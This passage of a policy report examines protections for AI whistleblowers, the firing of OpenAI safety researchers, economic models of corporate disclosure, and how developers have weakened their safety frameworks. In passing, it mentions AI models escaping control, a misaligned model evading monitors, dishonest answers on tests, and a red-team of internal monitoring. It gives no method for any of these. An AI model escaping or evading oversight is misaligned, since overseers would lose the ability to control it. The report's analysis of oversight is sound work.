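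| **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities fraud and some other frauds | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
| **Dodd-Frank Act** | People who report to the SEC | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill)** | Current and former employees; contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations | Federal authorities, Congress, superiors |

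The Illinois Act gives employees no right to sue, so someone who loses a job over a report has to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. That law does not require a minimum number of deaths for a report to be protected.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but workers there may still be better protected. The state's general whistleblower law includes contractors and, as LawAI notes, covers a danger to even one person. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Which law applies usually depends on where a person works, so New York's law does little for the many safety researchers in San Francisco.

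The EU AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If someone suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. No American law in the table clearly protects people who go public. A researcher in California probably could not use the directive against an American employer, however, because it works through the national laws of EU countries.

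Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin prefers it to SB 53 because it covers the whole industry, requires only a good-faith belief, and overrides agreements to send disputes to private arbitration. Congress had not passed the bill when she wrote in October 2025. It will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

### When safety is also a securities matter

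Employees of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and, since November 2026, Anthropic have additional protection because their employers are publicly listed. If an Anthropic engineer reasonably believes that the company's prospectus misdescribes its safety testing, she can report it as possible securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects her whether she goes to her supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the employer's decision to take action against her.

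The Dodd-Frank Act offers more money but protects fewer employees. To qualify under a 2018 Supreme Court decision, an employee must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation. She can then recover double back pay. If her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC also pays her between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. SB 53 offers no reward, so an employee who finds a false safety statement has a strong financial reason to report it to the SEC before the state.

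SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because it required departing employees to waive whistleblower awards in their exit agreements.

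### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. According to the San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders later told a Senate committee that employees also could not reveal that they had signed.

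OpenAI said it would remove some of the harsher terms, and it set up an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged employees from going to regulators. Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns* also gives the opposing view that OpenAI already had strong protections and that there was no evidence it was suppressing dissent. The written agreements make the second claim hard to accept, at least for public criticism.

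SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, as well as frontier developers' contracts that block disclosures under section 1102.5. A developer could not lawfully threaten to take away an employee's shares to stop her from contacting the Attorney General. But it could probably still pay someone to stay silent in public, because SB 53 does not protect public criticism. The San Francisco Public Press adds that the law does not address the kind of equity loss Saunders described. Still, if a company cancelled a researcher's shares after she reported a danger, she would have a good argument that this was retaliation. A former employee would first have to persuade a court that SB 53 still protected her.

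Another dispute from 2024 shows how the burden of proof might work. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security. According to Mowshowitz's earlier commentary *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the company told him that it fired him rather than warning him because of the memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. If SB 53 had applied and the memo described a catastrophic danger or a violation, the remark Aschenbrenner reported would have been powerful evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him without the memo.

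### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

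OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, without disclosing details. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and described its investigation as thorough (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). At least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report (cited in Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). Attackers could misuse such details, so the company had a legitimate interest in controlling them.

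The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter, and each gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
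- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. These accounts don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but shared something it didn't cover, and Wang could have kept her access by mistake but used it improperly. Outsiders would need the company's evidence to know whether either of these happened.

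Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, because they studied how models escape control and how to monitor them. Wang's case is less certain, because a program manager who coordinated work on severe risks would share responsibility for managing them, but one who mainly handled recruiting might not.

The larger problem is that the disclosures went to METR, which is not a public authority and whose staff are neither OpenAI's employees nor the researchers' superiors. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, but the statute protects disclosures to an investigator only if that person is also a covered employee. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in a post, which Nolan quotes, that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations. He thought such a law would probably be a bad idea, though he withheld judgment on the dismissals. Representative Greg Casar was more critical,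 writing that it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

Bullock is right about the current law, but his doubts about changing it are less convincing when the developer has chosen the evaluator. Evaluators get much of their information from employees, who will say less if they can lose their jobs over an answer the company later decides was too detailed. A limited rule could protect truthful answers to an evaluator the company appointed, on the subject the company asked it to examine, while still letting the company punish employees who pass on unrelated secrets. Illinois auditors will face the same problem from 2028, and so would the embedded evaluators that California's AB 1 proposes.

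The researchers might still have a claim if they had earlier reported a danger or violation inside OpenAI. If Balesni had told a superior, for example, that a planned model would break the framework's promises about monitoring, he would have to prove that he made this report, that he had reasonable cause for it, and that it contributed to his dismissal. Korbak would need to have made a similar report, because doing one's job may be a good reason not to be fired but isn't a protected disclosure. The October 8 letter can't serve as that report because they wrote it after OpenAI had dismissed them.

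If they proved those points, OpenAI would face a harder burden than theirs, because it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed each of them anyway. Access logs, written procedures and examples of similar dismissals in other departments would help it. In Wang's case, a record that she opened the executive's messages after her recruiting work had ended would help OpenAI much more than proof that her access remained active. A court would probably also ask why the company gave Korbak no written reason.

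OpenAI's board now has a warning, regardless of the outcome in court. The researchers addressed their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, according to TechCrunch's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. A general complaint about culture is a weaker red flag than a report of a specific violation, but directors who rely on employees to report problems should want to know whether employees have stopped. They could check whether reports to the anonymous channel fell after October 1 and ask someone outside management to interview the safety staff.

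### Jacob Coxon and the New York hearing

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 with a series of public posts about the danger of AI. CBS News called him the "Anthropic whistleblower", and *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed him among the whistleblowers due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5.

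Coxon told the council that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and staff no longer check it very carefully. Coxon testified voluntarily, but two other former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, which makes it harder for a former employer to argue that they broke a promise of confidentiality.

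Coxon was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 would probably not have protected him if he had given the same testimony while still employed in California. He testified to a city council, which is not one of the four recipients. His forecast also concerned the whole industry, so a court might not consider it a "specific" danger from one developer's activities. His remark about unchecked code is closer to a protected disclosure. If a developer's framework promised that people would review code written by AI, an employee who told the Attorney General that this review had stopped would be reporting a violation.

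Public warnings can attract attention that a confidential report would not. Days after Coxon resigned, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that White House adviser David Sacks wanted Anthropic's public offering paused until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. The offering went ahead in November.

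The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* calls the plan a first-in-the-nation incentive program for AI whistleblowers. A reward could help people who expect to lose their salary and unvested stock. It would do little for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share.

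### What do developers promise their own staff?

Some developers adopted reporting policies before SB 53 required them. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy let employees report to a manager, the legal or human resources department, or an anonymous hotline, and recognized their right to report to government agencies.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. That officer also helped decide whether to release models, so employees might have had to report a bad decision to the person who made it. The policy therefore promised a way to send complaints about the officer to one or more board members.

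OpenAI's policy covered a wider range of misconduct, while Anthropic's was more specific about how safety complaints could reach the board. SB 53 now requires both companies to report to directors every quarter, regardless of their policies.

Anthropic also promised in 2024 not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. That goes further than SB 53, which does not expressly protect public statements. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise more easily than it can escape a legal duty. If a large frontier developer put the same promise in its safety framework, any employee could report a breach to the Attorney General.

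## Do the rules make companies more candid or more guarded?

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, frontier developers have published fuller safety frameworks, and some have kept better records of changes to them. But many of their individual promises have become weaker or vaguer. Developers had begun loosening those promises before the law existed, so SB 53 can't fully explain the change.

Economic theory gives reasons to expect both effects. A company gains from showing that its product is safe, but regulators and plaintiffs can use any specific statement it publishes against it.

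### When does silence look bad?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may reveal almost everything they know even if no law requires it. Suppose four developers have each tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and customers know the tests took place. The models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, with higher scores being worse. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

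If four developers with scores from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) all stay silent, customers assume an average score of 2.5. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 would look better by publishing, so they do. Customers then assume that the two silent developers average 3.5, which gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

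Outsiders cannot treat silence as a sign of bad news when they cannot tell what a company knows. A silent developer may have a bad result, or it may never have run the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that companies with bad news can then hide among companies with no news. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged having no definitive test of long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that had such a test and disliked the result could look much the same from outside.

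SB 53 partly fixes this. If a developer's framework promises a particular test and the transparency report omits the result, readers have good reason to be suspicious. But they can't infer anything when the report omits a test that the framework never promised.

Unraveling also requires customers to care about the risk. People avoid a car that might injure them, but a business that buys a coding model won't necessarily pay more for one that is less likely to harm third parties, for example by attacking a hospital. Market pressure to disclose is therefore probably weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary product defects.

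### Could a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A company can avoid disclosing bad news by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell compare voluntary and mandatory disclosure of what companies know about their products' risks. They find that companies have more reason to investigate when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad results to themselves.

Suppose a developer is considering a $15 million test of a new model. The model's risk is equally likely to be low or high. The table shows the developer's profit in each case, in millions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of the test.

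| | Disclosure is voluntary | Disclosure is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds low risk | 100 | 100 |
| Tests and finds high risk | 45, by staying silent | 20 |
| Average profit after testing | 72.5 | 60 |
| Doesn't test | 45 | 52 |
| **Value of testing** | **27.5** | **8** |

An untested model earns less under the voluntary rule because customers suspect that a silent developer is hiding something, whereas under the mandatory rule they assume it doesn't know the risk. The test is therefore worth $27.5 million to the developer under the voluntary rule and $8 million under the mandatory one. If the test costs $15 million, the developer runs it only under the voluntary rule. The public then learns about the risk half the time, when the news is good. Under the mandatory rule, the public learns nothing because the developer doesn't test.

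Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can leave society better off, depending mainly on what testing costs and how customers respond. When companies would have tested anyway, a mandatory rule makes them disclose the bad results too.

In the model, the result depends on the liability rule. If companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, customers no longer need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If companies are liable only for negligence, they take enough care to avoid liability, and mandatory disclosure still discourages testing.

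The model leaves out a major reason to test frontier AI systems. In the model, companies learn about a risk only after choosing how carefully to make the product, whereas an AI developer can use a test to find a weakness and fix it before release. The developer also needs some tests to persuade large customers that its system works. Both reasons make deliberate ignorance less attractive than the example suggests.

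Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate what companies investigate. In practice, such rules have gaps. US regulations, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. SB 53 leaves even more to companies, letting them choose most of their own tests. Companies are therefore most tempted to avoid bad news by skipping tests that they haven't promised to run and that nobody expects.

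### Is it worth breaking a framework?

The expected penalty for a violation is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so if the state has a 20 percent chance of discovering and proving one, the expected penalty is at most $200,000. Even a developer that barely qualifies as "large" under the Act takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours.

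Suppose a listed developer with $10 billion in revenue skips an outside test it promised in its framework, releases a model three weeks early and gains $30 million in profit. The figures below are assumptions for comparing the size of the costs the developer might face.

| Cost | Loss if it happens | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalties for three violations | $3 million | 20% | $0.6 million |
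| Profit lost when customers leave | $50 million | 20% | $10 million |
| Settlement with investors | $400 million | 5% | $20 million |
| Additional injury claims | $2 billion | 0.5% | $10 million |
| **Total** | | | **$40.6 million** |

On these numbers, skipping the test is a bad decision, but the SB 53 penalty adds almost nothing to the deterrent, while investor claims provide half of it. A private developer that faced no investor claims would expect to lose only $20.6 million, so it would gain by breaking its promise.

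Raising the private company's SB 53 penalties tenfold would bring its expected costs to $26 million, still less than the gain. Doubling the chance of discovery instead would bring them to $31.2 million. An auditor or a protected whistleblower would deter this company more than a much larger fine would.

SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have made the fine itself matter more. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, a first harmful violation could have meant a fine of up to $100 million.

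The least certain number in the table is the cost of lost customers. Businesses may object to a broken safety promise but keep using the best model, though a serious incident is harder to ignore. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The company did this without paying any SB 53 penalty.

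A developer can also reduce its exposure by wording its framework more vaguely. If the framework had said that the company "may" use outside testers, skipping the test would not have broken SB 53, and investors would probably have had no false statement to sue over. Even if customers reacted just as badly, the expected cost would fall to $20 million and the early release would be profitable, though the model would be no safer. Delaware law doesn't stop directors from approving the vaguer wording, although it forbids them from knowingly breaking the law for profit.

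### How specific are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, mostly as they stood before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave lower marks to discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments. Two of the researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

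Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and OpenAI was second at 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and xAI 16 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so solutions to much of the gap were already known.

That was especially true of corporate governance, where the best provisions would have earned 75 percent but the median company scored 20 percent. Seven companies had no provision for internal audits of AI risk. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. OpenAI scored only 25 percent for encouraging employees to speak up, because its voluntary framework did not rule out retaliation. SB 53 now bans retaliation against covered employees whatever a company's framework says.

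These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly and one that ignores its ambitious promises would score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The scores are most useful for showing how little in these documents an outsider could have held the companies to.

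The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey, with a cutoff of June 3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on the index's four-point scale. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

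The Future of Life Institute's summary shows that Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, higher than its overall grade. The reviewers found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But they thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

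OpenAI had shared the top grade of C+ with Anthropic in the December 2025 edition, according to a Los Angeles Times story on Magzter. A fall from C+ to C is too small to show much about SB 53, particularly because the experts choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though it left the grading to the panel.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency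 in AI Is on the Decline* points out. They also scored several new companies.

The large developers' scores clustered in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, customers do not reward openness enough to produce the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

Asking specific questions seems to help. The average score had risen from 37 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers first required companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. Each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the AI Safety Index's survey for the first time in December 2025. SB 53 lists topics for a framework but contains few questions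 this precise.

### Have the promises become vaguer?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, covering 12 revisions and 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied or how strongly it bound the company. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

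That figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as an improvement, fewer than half of all changes were for the worse. The frameworks now cover more subjects, but developers have loosened many of their earlier commitments.

Zhu also checked whether a company's own account of a revision was enough to tell a reader what had changed. For 64 percent of material changes, the account did not clearly identify the change, and for 30 percent it did not even point to the right group of commitments. Developers left out 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. This doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide bad news, since the people who write these summaries may be proudest of what they added.

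SB 53 has not visibly made companies clearer about what they change. They failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67 percent in the five after. Zhu does not claim that the law caused the difference, and the comparison is weak because the two sets of revisions came from different mixes of companies. The earlier ones came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the later ones included Meta, Microsoft and Naver, but not OpenAI.

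Another limitation is that Claude models did much of the coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's final codes on whether an account had described a change clearly or only hinted at it, but matched them much more closely on whether a promise had become weaker.

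Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models. In the 2024 version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Both versions predate SB 53. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally. It now commits to delay only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also no longer requires a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, and now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

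Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening these commitments, so it was candid about the main change. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, and Anthropic's explanation did not clearly identify 58 of them. For instance, Anthropic did not mention there that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, for five other revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Anthropic's written summaries of that revision left out or obscured two of those changes.

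Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which introduced its separate SB 53 framework, that it had endorsed the law because developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks. Zhu found that this framework includes a list of changes and a promise to justify material updates within 30 days, which closely follows the Act. But Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers could not check the list against the old text.

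Anthropic's commitment to security audits became both firmer and vaguer in its SB 53 framework. Its earlier voluntary policy had said the company would develop plans for audits, which it expected to include sample checks of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. In the SB 53 framework, the company states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new sentence describes a current practice rather than a plan, but it's much harder to say what would violate it.

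OpenAI made its largest documented revision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, months before California enacted SB 53. Zhu found that 30 of 32 material changes to existing commitments weakened them. In the original framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access when it released models. The second version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of 12 changes did not mention this reduction. The list did disclose that OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

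OpenAI's May 2026 framework for SB 53 is also less firm than its Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" outside input. A cautious lawyer would prefer the newer wording, since breaking a promise in a legally required document can lead to penalties. But OpenAI had already moved in this direction a year earlier, so the law may have reinforced an existing habit.

Microsoft provides more direct evidence that legal duties can lower a voluntary standard. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review once a year.

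xAI published no account of its revision in June 2026, in which Zhu found 44 material changes. It replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could give dishonest answers in a test with a general standard of acceptable risk. If xAI relies on that document to comply with SB 53, it would have to explain why it published no justification for the change.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, because the company already knows what it edited. A developer could still abandon a promise, but investors, employees and regulators would find out without comparing two long documents line by line.

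Even a perfect list would cover only the documents, not whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to assess this, partly because there are no standardized external audits.

### What do developers reveal about internal use?

The public does not see the summaries that developers send to California about risks from internal use of their models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies which facts about internal use developers should disclose or make public.

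Developers do volunteer some information. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model were on average four times as productive, and OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Both statements help outsiders judge how much AI research is now done by AI, but they are also good advertising for the companies' products.

Charnock and colleagues also want developers to report less flattering facts, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. If a developer disclosed that its agents often work for two days unsupervised and that people review 10 percent of their changes, a regulator would learn far more about the risk of losing control than it would from a productivity figure.

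Companies have some good reasons for keeping such facts private. A description of the monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Data on how a company divides its computing power might reveal its research strategy and push competitors to automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They concede that companies would still have some reason to withhold information, since a regulator may dislike what it reads.

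Anthropic let David Rein of METR spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security systems, although SB 53 did not require it to. He found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies may still disclose more when they are compelled to. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, and both figures count the same kind of event, investigators learned of about three times as many escapes as the public did.

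### Evidence from mining, data breaches and whistleblowing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations shaped SB 53, used examples from consumer products and energy to argue for transparency backed by independent checks. Those examples cannot show how large an effect a disclosure law has, but researchers in other fields have measured the effects of some such laws.

The most encouraging study is about mine safety. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, even though a federal agency already published the same records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by these companies with other mines, before and after the change, in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). At the listed companies' mines, safety citations fell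 by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, and labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.

The information was not new, so the researchers attribute the effect to greater awareness of it. This suggests that AI safety records might matter more if developers had to put them in reports that investors and directors already read. But a mining disaster had just killed 29 people, and listed companies may have reacted to it more strongly than private ones. The mining companies were also disclosing citations issued by federal inspectors, whereas frontier developers mostly report on themselves. And catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure a 13 percent reduction.

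Laws that require companies to tell people about stolen personal data are closer to SB 53's incident reporting requirement. American states adopted these laws at different times, so their effects can be estimated by comparing states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, makes this comparison for 2002 to 2009 and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

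The study measured identity theft from consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, but many victims never complain or never learn how a thief got their data. It also can't separate the effect of better security at companies from that of people protecting themselves after a warning. The benefit of warning people barely exists under SB 53, because reports go to the state and not to potential victims. Breach laws also apply to much smaller events. A developer might go years without an incident serious enough to report under SB 53, so it would have fewer occasions to learn from reporting.

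Research on whistleblowing supports both protection and rewards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

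Health care differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards, and the study could include only exposed frauds. Still, the difference is large, and SB 53 offers employees no reward.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal hotline reports from American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). A one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlement costs over three years. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the hotlines may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason for directors not to assume that an empty quarterly report under SB 53 is good news.

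All four studies concern harms that are common enough to be counted. They make it plausible that disclosure and protected reporting can modestly improve safety when someone can check the facts. None tests a law under which companies write most of their own standards.

### Do large developers want to burden their rivals?

Critics of OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 suspect that the company would benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Spending $5 million a year on compliance would be 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.05 percent for one earning $10 billion.

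SB 53 is a poor tool for this purpose. It places few duties on smaller frontier developers, and most startups never train a model large enough for the Act to apply. Companies just above the threshold have the most reason to complain, though $5 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The suspicion is more plausible for the monitoring and security rules that OpenAI has since requested, which would require substantial engineering and computing power. It also fits AB 1's lower computing threshold, which would cover more companies.

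OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and asked for stricter rules only after the July attack, so its record doesn't fit a simple plan to exclude competitors.

Anthropic may have another reason for its support. It has described to investors the disadvantage of being more open than competitors, and a law that makes every large developer publish a framework reduces that disadvantage. This motive is also self-interested, but the law gives the public more information about Anthropic's rivals without keeping anyone out of the market.

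A better test of motives is whether large developers accept rules that burden them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audits, which apply only to large developers. But Anthropic praised SB 53 for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures, and OpenAI has used that flexibility to replace a commitment with "may". Large developers may like these laws more because compliance requires so little of them than because it burdens rivals.
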